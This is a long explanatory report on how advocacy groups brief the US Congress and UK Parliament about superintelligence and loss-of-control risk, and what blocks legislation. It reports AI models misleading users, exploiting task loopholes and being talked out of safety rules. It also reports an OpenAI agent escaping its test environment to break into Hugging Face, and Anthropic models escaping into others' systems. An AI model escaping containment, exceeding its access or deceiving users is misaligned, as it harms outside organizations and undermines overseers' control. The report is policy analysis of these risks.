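# Bringing superintelligence risk to the US Congress: how advocates work and what stands in the way of federal law

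## What are advocates asking Congress to do?

Since 2023, advocacy groups have been meeting members of the US Congress and their staff to warn about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but the groups fear that people could lose control of one and that this could end in human extinction. They want federal law to prevent this, but they disagree about what the law should do. Some would start by making AI companies publish their safety plans. Others want Congress to outlaw superintelligence, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill to do that.

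### Superintelligence and loss of control

People use the word "superintelligence" in several ways. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the danger. They distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match humans across cognitive tasks and would probably come earlier.

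Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a lower bar. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and most researchers would call a system that merely matches people AGI. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In a post that day, Sanders described a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control", which makes loss of control part of the definition, though that claim still needs to be argued for. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.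 Advocates can't assume that congressional staff understand "superintelligence" as they do.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It differs from misuse, where someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive disasters from misuse. They worry more about loss of control because it might be permanent. Their reasons for expecting superintelligence to bring it about go roughly like this:

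1. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behavior line by line. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, the model's weights, and nobody can reliably read a goal off those numbers or write one in.
2. Current training leaves faults that developers have tried and failed to remove. Users can still talk models out of their safety rules. Models exploit loopholes in the tasks they are set, and sometimes mislead the people using them.
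3. Companies are using AI to do AI research. If AI takes over that research entirely, each generation of systems could help build a better one, and systems far beyond human ability might follow within months or a few years. Some independent forecasters put the likeliest date for automated AI research between 2028 and 2033.
4. A system that was far more capable than its makers, and that pursued a goal they had not intended, could disempower them for good. People might die because the system acted to stop them building a rival, or simply as a side effect of whatever it was pursuing.

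Many researchers agree that present models have these faults but doubt that the faults lead to catastrophe. They mainly object that the argument skims over the period in between, when people will be using, testing and repairing steadily more capable systems and limiting what those systems can access. A dangerous fault should therefore appear while people can still fix it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued along these lines that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. Scher and colleagues reply that the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. Much of the disagreement is about whether warning signs would appear early enough to help.

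In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had also escaped test environments and got into other organizations' systems (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). These incidents fell well short of a full loss of control, since the companies could still switch the models off, but they make it harder to dismiss the idea as science fiction.

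Expert estimates of the danger vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything, while the majority gave a lower chance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, said 20% that year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. These are personal judgments, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check them against. But the case for legislation doesn't depend on the high figures, since a member of Congress who thinks catastrophe improbable could still find a 10% chance intolerable. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants to guard against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less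 deadly.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

The evidence that advocates cite most readily is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement carries weight because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

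This sentence is very useful to lobbyists because the people building the technology have acknowledged the danger in writing, so a skeptical staffer can't easily dismiss it as an outsider's fantasy. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Leahy and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the sentence twice. But it contains no probability, date or policy. Someone can agree with every word and still oppose every bill in Congress, and the chief executives who signed it have gone on building more powerful systems.

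Scher and colleagues describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which none stops because each expects the others to carry on without it. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him anyway. This problem is the basic reason for going to Congress, since a federal statute can bind all the American companies at once. A statute is also harder to undo than a company's promise or a president's order.

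### From safety plans to a ban

The mildest proposals call for voluntary guidelines. In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced one such bill. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish advice on deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported.

The lightest binding demand is that companies publish safety plans. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would have to explain how they test these models and what they will do if one proves dangerous. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted a federal bill on safety planning in 2025. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert and former Walmart lawyer, sees support in both parties for mandatory reporting on companies' safety frameworks and on incidents,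 according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The weakness of this approach is that companies might still set their own standards. Casar has criticized the industry's voluntary commitments for the same reason, saying that relying on firms' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

Government testing means officials don't have to rely on what a company tells them about its model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a testing program at the Department of Energy in 2025. Testing alone doesn't give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model, so some advocates also want shutdown powers, the legal authority to order a company to switch off a model or abandon a project. According to Newsweek, "kill switch" bills are among those waiting in committee.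 The Center for AI Policy openly supported such powers from the beginning. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* says that governments need to be "prepared to shut projects down".

A licensing law requires a company to get approval before it builds, whereas a law that gives officials only a shutdown power lets the company build until they intervene. The Center for AI Policy made licensing its main proposal, with independent auditors to evaluate the models, and treated safety planning as a smaller step that Congress might take. Advocacy groups often pair a policy they think is necessary with a more modest one they think could pass.

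A pause would halt the development of more advanced AI until stated conditions are met. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has called for one, comparing AI to nuclear technology, which the country also had to learn to limit. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules. Amodei has said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, which he considers unlikely.

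A ban is a lasting legal prohibition on developing superintelligence. ControlAI asks for a worldwide one.

Whether a ban is stricter than a pause depends on what the law covers. A ban confined to superintelligence could leave today's AI products alone, while a pause on all advanced development would stop next year's models immediately. Leahy and Alfour rely on this difference. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if it acts alone, but they oppose a moratorium on new American data centers. Companies could respond by improving their algorithms, using existing centers or moving abroad, they argue, and the United States would weaken itself in the meantime. They think limits on the chips and models that lead toward superintelligence should take effect only once enough countries have joined an agreement.

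MIRI's researchers go much further and want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt until superintelligence can be developed safely, possibly for decades. The halt would ban any new training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many.

Lawmakers have mostly shown interest in the lighter proposals. On November 19, 2026, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an informal group called the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Smalley reports that its founders list loss of control among their concerns but want "targeted" measures. George Whitesides, a California Democrat and one of the caucus's three chairs, says the choice between doing nothing and banning AI is a false one. Trump opposes international control of AI and describes its development as a race with China that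 the United States has to win.

### The main groups

All of these except the Center for AI Policy are still active.

- ControlAI campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence, and says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025.
- The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy, and organized the 2023 extinction statement.
- MIRI studies the risks of superintelligence and has drafted an international agreement to halt its development.
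- The Future of Life Institute organized the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- The Alliance for Secure AI wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for their bill but stopped short of endorsing the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".
- PauseAI US is a grassroots group that organizes volunteers to protest and to press their representatives for a pause.
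- The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for about two years and closed in 2025, when it ran out of money.

### How Congress is set up

Congress has two chambers. The House of Representatives has 435 voting members, one for each district, and the Senate has 100, two for each state. A bill normally becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. The president can veto a bill and, being elected separately, may come from a party that controls neither chamber. Advocates deal with two kinds of congressional staff. Staff in a member office work for one representative or senator and can help get that person's name on a statement or a bill. Committee staff work for a committee, which handles the bills on its subject. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, largely decides which bills get a hearing or a vote. A campaign can therefore win over dozens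 of member offices and still fail to get its bill considered in committee.

Republicans control both chambers until January 3, 2027, when Democrats take over after winning the November elections. Democrats will have 56 senators, including two independents who caucus with them (Stevenson, 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). They had won 258 House seats by November 22 (CBS News, 2026, *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*), and NBC News expects a final count of 259 to 176. Democratic committee chairs will then be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's approval, but Trump will still be able to veto bills. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

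## What happens when advocates brief a congressional office?

Most briefings begin with an email to someone the advocate has never met. They last about half an hour, and the member of Congress usually doesn't attend. The most detailed public account comes from Akash Wasil, who held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety. Wasil had written about politics at college but had done little policy work. In a published conversation, Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, he recalls first asking 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice. Few of them had discussed AI risk with congressional staff. People in the field worried that a clumsy newcomer could do harm, and one prominent figure told him not to go.

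### Getting the meeting

Wasil sent one mass email to staffers who handle technology policy. It named his employer, explained its work in a line or two, and mentioned that he was preparing comments on AI accountability for a federal agency. The number of replies impressed him. He doubts any other subject would have got him so many meetings, because in the spring of 2023 offices knew AI was important but knew very little else about it.

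Advocates now face much more competition. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who reported working on AI issues in 2025, which is a quarter of all federal lobbyists and six or seven for every member of Congress. The great majority represent corporate interests. *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026), a job advertisement from the advocacy group ControlAI, describes a typical day as emailing dozens of staffers in the morning and meeting offices in the afternoon. ControlAI wanted someone who could tolerate hearing "no" dozens of times, and didn't require a technical background.

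Member offices mostly share the same hierarchy, though each member can run the place as he or she likes. In rough order of influence:

- The chief of staff runs the office.
- The legislative director oversees its policy work.
- Legislative assistants each handle several subjects, and AI may be one of them.
- Legislative correspondents mainly answer constituents' letters.
- Interns and fellows come last, unless the member happens to trust one of them as the office's expert on AI.

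Wasil mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, along with a few legislative directors. A legislative assistant can recommend a bill to the member but can't agree to it on the member's behalf, so even after a very good meeting, someone more senior still has to accept the recommendation.

A member can also bypass the staff by inviting colleagues directly, though few advocates can count on a senator to do this for them. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

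### The half hour

Wasil met staffers in their offices or over Zoom. He asked whether they had questions or would rather hear about his work first, and they usually wanted him to start. He introduced himself and the Center for AI Safety. Once the extinction statement he had helped draft was out, he cited that too. Then he described the security risks of advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulating it, and stopped for questions. He listed loss of control among other dangers but rarely made it his main point, which he later thought was a mistake.

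Some staffers asked more about extinction, while others asked what a large language model was, what to do about deepfakes, or how the country could regulate AI without losing to China. Members' concerns are just as varied. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a private gathering in 2026 where representatives brought up federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, AI-generated pornography, military systems that might refuse to fire, and energy use. An advocate who wants to discuss superintelligence can easily spend half the meeting on questions like these.

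Anything an advocate leaves with an office has to be short. Wasil's comments to the federal agency were more than 20 pages long, which he later regretted. Halfway through his trip, he started bringing a single printed page that described the Center for AI Safety and summarized the proposals. He also wished he had brought business cards.

Volunteers can now get ready-made briefing materials. Alon Torres offers a printable handout for legislators and a page for advocates, made with resources from ControlAI and PauseAI. The advocates' page, *Cheat Sheet*, has statistics to quote, replies to common objections such as "Sounds like science fiction", and a reminder that the aim is to build a relationship rather than deliver a pitch. Torres attributes some of the advice to "140+ congressional briefings". These appear to be ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers, most of whom were British, so a Senate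 aide may question a volunteer who repeats the phrase. PauseAI also trains people in person. Its 2026 conference combined lobbying practice with real meetings and a protest, according to one attendee's *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*.

ControlAI ends each briefing by asking the lawmaker to support its campaign publicly. The Center for AI Policy asked offices to back particular legislation. Staffers often respond by asking for a draft bill. Many of those Wasil met asked whether he had bill text for the licensing system he was describing, and he didn't. A staffer with a hundred other priorities won't design a licensing system, but may well edit a short bill that someone else has written. Wasil concluded that people take an advocate more seriously if they bring a draft.

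Staffers also want to know who else supports a proposal. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, says one of the questions he heard most was "What does group X think about your policy?" In his experience, most offices only want to support a bill that has a good chance of passing, and that depends partly on who is for and against it.

Wasil later sent his finished comments to everyone he had met and wrote personally to those who had shown real interest. A minority kept in touch, sending questions or offering to work on proposals with him. He thinks this minority accounted for most of what the trip achieved.

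### What came of Wasil's meetings

Wasil had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction. Few did, and some told him they were already quite worried. But they mostly didn't intend to do anything about it, and were glad that someone else was. At about 10% of offices, which would be five to seven, staff told him the member was very interested and was thinking of introducing a bill or taking a leading part in someone else's. He counted about four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help legislation along. Three worked for Democrats and one for a Republican.

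These are one advocate's impressions of the offices that answered his email, so the proportions may well be too high for Congress as a whole. They are also more than three years old. Staff now know a lot more about AI, so more of them could be interested, or more could have already made up their minds.

One reader of the account objected that Wasil had described Congress without using the words "committee" or "chair". It's a good objection, since even an enthusiastic aide can do little to move a bill if their member sits on the wrong committee. Wasil agreed that the committee process was extremely important, especially for anyone pushing a specific bill, but he had gone to raise awareness and find out how offices were thinking. Advocates who want to pass a law would need to choose their meetings differently.

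Advocates may also find senior committee members harder to win over than junior staff. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports the views of a Democratic ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on a committee, who spoke anonymously in September 2026. The lawmaker said that people who arrived with extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The lawmaker also wanted a special committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" for staff to spend time learning about the subject if such a committee could do it for them. Ranking members often become chairs when their party wins control of the chamber.

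### The Center for AI Policy

Unlike Wasil in 2023, the Center for AI Policy had a draft bill and the time to return to the offices it had briefed. Wasil introduced several of his friendlier contacts to its founders and helped draft the bill. The center launched in June 2023 and had held 406 congressional meetings by the spring of 2025, with an average of about six full-time staff.

Green-Lowe says the group had 30-minute meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. The group's 406 meetings don't quite support this. Over seven or eight quarters, they would allow quarterly meetings with only 50 to 60 people, and Congress has 535 member offices plus the committees. The quarterly meetings may have started late, or the group may have had a fairly small set of people in mind. Those could be the right people if they include the staff who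 handle AI bills, and Green-Lowe does report repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers. To meet other people, the group held happy hours and panels on subjects such as AI and music, where staff who would never have booked a meeting about catastrophe might still hear about it.

Its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, came out in April 2024. In the second edition, a year later, private auditors would examine the most advanced models, and a small federal office could block a release if it found the audit unsatisfactory. The bill would also let groups of people sue over an AI disaster that cost them at least $1 billion, and would require wholesalers to report large sales of AI chips. The second edition relied more on auditors and less on bureaucracy than the first, in the hope of attracting Republicans. Green-Lowe calls the bill a proof of concept and doesn't mention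 any member of Congress introducing it.

The group had more success with other people's bills. Three offices accepted its edits to their drafts, such as changes that gave a safety office more power or protected its officials' financial independence. Green-Lowe wouldn't identify the offices, because naming them would seriously breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check how much the edits changed. None of the three bills passed. Several offices also invited the group to propose additions to the yearly defense and spending bills, which Congress treats as must-pass. The group submitted fifteen proposals but closed before Congress had finished work on either the defense or the spending bills.

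The immediate cause was a lack of money. In 2025 Green-Lowe warned donors that the organization would have to shut within about 30 days, and that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make things harder for later advocates, but it did not raise enough. The organization was partly at fault because it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. The staff also disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early.

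Donors are generally wary of this kind of work because bad lobbying might make AI safety a partisan issue or lead to a bad law, whereas a failed research project mostly wastes money. Groups that want to lobby freely also tend to register as 501(c)(4) organizations, as the Center for AI Policy and ControlAI's American arm did. Gifts to these groups aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations can't make them. One former employee says nobody really knows whether those 406 meetings made much difference.

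### ControlAI's American numbers

ControlAI tries to reach members of Congress themselves, asks them to support a ban, and tracks the results as a company tracks sales. According to its plan for funding an expansion, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, about one employee had met 18 members and briefed more than 90 congressional offices in five months.

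A favorable review, lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, gives the same results but credits them to about 1.2 full-time staff over roughly nine months. Its two writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and declare this conflict of interest. They had no obvious reason to make ControlAI look slower than it was. Nine months also fits the other dates better, since ControlAI's American arm registered to lobby in July 2025 and Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, had already reported 90-plus offices in March. The five months may start from when the employee began work in earnest.

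The headline figure on ControlAI's American page, "100+ briefings for members of Congress and staff", counts both groups together, so it doesn't mean that 100 members have attended a briefing. Since 18 and 90 make 108, the figure may describe the same meetings again.

By August 2026, ControlAI claimed on its homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, to have briefed more than 400 lawmakers across the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, up from 279 in March, but it gave no separate American total. MIRI doesn't appear to have published a count of its own meetings.

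The most useful number would be the conversion rate, the share of briefed lawmakers who then publicly support the campaign. ControlAI puts this at about one in two in Britain, and its homepage lists more than 125 supporters there and more than 30 in Canada. For the United States, it publishes only the number of briefings and constituent messages. It gives no American conversion rate, and it would be rash to assume the rate matches Britain's.

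### Could 18 people brief all of Congress?

Miotti and colleagues say that $50 million a year would let them hire about 18 full-time advocates for Congress and also pay for a good deal of advertising and work in other countries. In principle, the advocates could meet every member of Congress within three to six months. Each would take about 30 of the 535 members and would need to see five to ten a month.

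That sounds manageable, but it's faster than ControlAI has gone so far.

| | Members met per advocate per month | Time for 18 advocates to meet all 535 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, at its fastest | 10 | 3 months |
| Plan, at its slowest | 5 | 6 months |
| Actual pace, if 18 members took five months | 3.6 | 8 months |
| Actual pace, if 18 members took nine months | 1.7 | 18 months |

The pace could improve. ControlAI expects later recruits to do at least as well as the first, since they can learn from what has already worked, and a member who has had a good meeting may recommend one to a colleague. But the first 18 members were probably among the easiest to get, and Solender noted on September 11, 2026, that the House had just four more days in session before the November election. Miotti and colleagues are confident that 18 people could handle the number of meetings, but concede that those people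 might spend a significant part of their time with staff instead of members.

If advocates did manage to brief all 535 offices, every member would have heard the argument at least once. That would be a real change, because Miotti and colleagues say that most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard of the 2023 extinction statement. The meetings would also help advocates find allies. If Wasil's proportions held across all the offices, which is very uncertain, about 50 offices would be interested in legislating, and 30 to 40 well-placed staffers would care a lot about extinction. A bill would easily find sponsors, but it would still be far short of the 218 votes that make a majority in a full House, or the 60 normally needed to get past a filibuster in the Senate.

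One meeting with each office wouldn't hold its attention for long. The Center for AI Policy's director estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A single briefing would use up that time, and lobbyists for the AI companies would be back the following month. Wasil thought AI moved up an office's list of priorities largely through repetition. Half an hour is also too short for a member to learn enough to judge whether a bill defines superintelligence sensibly, or to defend the bill against a colleague who says it would hand the future to China.

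ControlAI is more optimistic about first meetings. Miotti and colleagues say a single honest conversation is often enough to bring someone on board. Yet they give their whole $50 million program, including advertising, only about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, and they say that estimate is mostly gut feeling.

### Politeness and influence

Congressional staff are supposed to be nice to visitors, so, as Wasil points out, none of them was going to tell him he had wasted their time. Green-Lowe says even the most unwelcome group can often get a meeting or two with a junior legislative correspondent, because humoring people is easier than offending them. The number of meetings therefore measures how hard the advocates worked, but is weak evidence of whether they persuaded anyone.

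An introduction is a better sign, since the staffer risks some reputation on the visitor. Some of Wasil's contacts introduced him to colleagues, and two of these introductions were to members of Congress. A staffer who shares an unpublished draft shows more trust, because a leak could embarrass the office, and accepting an edit to that draft is even better evidence. All of this happens in private, so the public has to rely on the advocate's account.

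Anyone can check a lawmaker's public statement, but it is harder to work out what caused it. In Britain, ControlAI counts a lawmaker's declaration only if it explicitly mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, and only if ControlAI has already briefed that person. These sensible rules exclude a lot of vague talk about AI being scary, but they can't establish that the lawmaker spoke out because of the briefing.

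Events in September 2026 show why it is hard to credit briefings for what members of Congress later say. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, posted that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees backed him up. Within days, Solender reported, dozens of members were calling for urgent action, most of them Democrats but a handful Republicans. Earlier briefings may have made some of these members quicker to respond, but the trigger was a resignation and the publicity that followed. An advocacy group that measured its influence by counting statements from members it had briefed would have overstated the effect of its briefings.

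Cosponsorship, where a member formally adds his or her name to a colleague's bill, is a firmer commitment, because Congress publishes the names and the member has to answer for a particular text. But a member may risk little by cosponsoring, since most bills never leave committee and members know this. Members show stronger support when they do things they can do only so often, such as giving the issue hearing time, offering an amendment or voting against their party's leaders.

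The Center for AI Policy publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted its endorsement in their press releases. This was another encouraging sign, because the offices could have been polite without quoting the group and evidently thought its name would help them.

The best test would be to compare the offices that advocates briefed with similar offices they didn't, and see which did more over the following year. Researchers would need a list of who had met whom to do this.

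### Lobbying disclosure

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and organizations that employ their own lobbyists must register with Congress once their lobbying passes certain thresholds. A firm must register separately for each client. Registrants must then file quarterly updates and another when the work ends, as ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* explains. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Unpaid volunteers don't have to register.

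*Lobbying Report* (2026), a filing signed on July 15, 2026, is a good example of the information the public gets. It appears to come from a group called the AI Policy Network. The Delaware address matches the one that Skyline Capitol, a Washington lobbying firm, gave for the group when registering it as a client, and Skyline's contact person, Clay White, is among the lobbyists named. The form has fields for total income or spending on lobbying, the issues and bills involved, the lobbyists' names, and any senior government jobs they previously held.

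The group listed "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" among its lobbying issues. It named many bills, including the AI Risk Evaluation Act, several measures on chip exports, and the House and Senate versions of the annual defense bill. It also lobbied for federal funding for research on aligning and controlling AI. Its seven lobbyists include two former members of Congress and former aides to both Republicans and Democrats, one of whom worked for Nancy Pelosi when she was Speaker of the House. Lobbyists with that background don't need to start with a mass email. ControlAI, by contrast, describes its staff as remarkably junior and says it would need a much larger budget to hire advocates with strong networks.

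The group listed only the Senate and the House of Representatives on the form as the parts of government the lobbyists contacted. The law doesn't require it to name offices or report how many meetings it held. The public filings show whether a registered group lobbied on superintelligence in a given quarter and roughly how much it earned or spent, but not whether ControlAI met 18 members of Congress or who they were.

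## How does lobbying Parliament differ from lobbying Congress?

In Britain the government can pass almost any bill it adopts, so a campaign has to win over ministers, either directly or through the politicians they depend on. Nobody in Washington has that much power, but any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and a committee chair can hold hearings on it. ControlAI calls its British campaign a proof of concept for the United States. The campaign has collected many signatures but has not yet produced a law against superintelligence.

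### ControlAI's British campaign

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in December 2024 with about three advisers and no contacts in Parliament. It works in five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and parliamentary action. Each step requires a little more of the politician than the one before, and the group counts how many politicians reach each step.

The outreach consisted mostly of emails to strangers. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that first looking for politicians who already cared about AI was slow, and that writing to everyone worked better. Many people replied only after several reminders, and some thanked the adviser for persisting. Each meeting ended with a request for an introduction to a colleague.

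In Parliament, a briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and the politician usually attends. García Martínez had briefed more than 70 politicians by mid-May 2025 and held only eight further meetings with staff alone, whereas Akash Wasil, in Washington, met almost only staff. Staffing explains much of the difference. A British MP has three to five employees, who mostly handle constituents' problems, and many members of the House of Lords have none. A US representative can employ 18 people full time, so an aide can usually attend instead.

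Most of the politicians García Martínez met knew AI only from occasionally using chatbots. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian was confident that if a company's project became too dangerous, its board would step in. The adviser would show them who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, explain that engineers train AI systems without fully understanding them, and compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before the public uses them. The adviser would then ask them to sign ControlAI's own statement.

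That statement is only a few sentences long. It refers to the 2023 warning and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It then calls on Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but doesn't call for a ban.

The promise comes from the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto. In July 2025 Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament that the government was still "looking at the case for legislation" to fulfill it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A Labour MP could therefore sign without defying the party, and an opposition MP could sign to remind Labour of its promise. The wording on extinction is also fairly easy to accept, since it only reports what scientists and company heads have said. Signing therefore doesn't show that an MP would vote to ban superintelligence.

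### How many politicians signed?

By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed supported the campaign. A year later, the review by lgonza and a co-author reported a conversion rate of about 48.5%, excluding anyone who already supported the cause or who signed without a meeting.

If both rates cover the whole campaign up to their dates, roughly 60% of the later briefings must have succeeded. The advisers had probably got better at briefing, and they could show each new politician a longer list of colleagues who had signed. Some politicians may also have been briefed early and signed months later, which would raise the rate even if the briefings hadn't improved.

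By May 5, 2026, the campaign had 125 signatories and had held just over 160 meetings. A 48.5% conversion rate would produce only about 78 signatures from that many meetings. Most of the other 47 or so probably signed by email or before their meeting started, and the review attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. The conversion rate also covers only politicians who agreed to meet, and most evidently didn't, since ControlAI says it wrote to every lawmaker.

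Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The 46 or so MPs were about 7% of the Commons. The other 32 of the 125 belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which can't make law on national security. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the count, so some of those 32 have probably left office.

Far fewer people went on to speak publicly about superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues counted 21 public declarations by British lawmakers the group had briefed, when the campaign had about 120 supporters. Signing a statement someone else has written is much easier than explaining superintelligence to skeptical colleagues.

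### Two debates and an amendment

The campaign says it led to two debates in the House of Lords, and one of them was probably the debate on superintelligent AI on January 29, 2026. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker in that debate recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on research on human embryos well before scientists could keep an embryo alive for that long. The comparison is useful to the campaign because it shows that a country can regulate a technology before it exists. But the debate didn't change any law.

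Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, then tried to change one. On March 18, 2026, with ControlAI's help, he proposed new clause 12, or NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs cosponsored it. The full text appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 would have allowed the government to take "last-resort" powers to shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them. To use the powers, a minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

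- Something had compromised an important computer network.
- An AI system running in a data center had caused this or contributed to it.
- The result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to human life or disruption of critical infrastructure.

The minister would have had to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days, and operators could have challenged some emergency actions in the High Court. Data centers would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills.

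NC12 was meant for an emergency that had already begun, and it wouldn't have stopped anyone from developing superintelligence. It also covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so a model that a company was still testing in private, like the one that later broke into Hugging Face, might well have fallen outside it.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that NC12 could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. This is a generous reading, because the phrase "superintelligent AI" appears only in a list of possible causes of emergencies that ministers would have had to consider in a report every six months.

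The Commons debated NC12 on June 16, 2026. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organizations when a threat to their networks endangered national security, according to Parliament's official record (Hansard, 2026). He said the government could, for instance, order one to isolate an AI model. Those organizations include large data centers, so the powers Sobel wanted may have overlapped with the bill more than his supporters thought. Sobel asked for a meeting, and NC12 never went to a vote.

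MPs did vote on three other proposals that day and rejected them all, by 77 votes to 255, 151 to 258 and 162 to 246, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The government's amendments passed. Sobel would almost certainly have lost if he had forced a vote.

He then urged the House of Lords to take up the idea, in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that peers (members of the Lords) demanded a kill switch in early September. The government refused. According to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use it or build another.

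On October 19, however, the government proposed its own amendment to the same bill, to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes what is probably the same amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Sobel and ControlAI may have helped put AI on the agenda for this bill, but the July break-in at Hugging Face also gave ministers an obvious reason to act. The government chose powers to investigate rather than the shutdown powers Sobel had asked for.

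### Is a British AI law coming?

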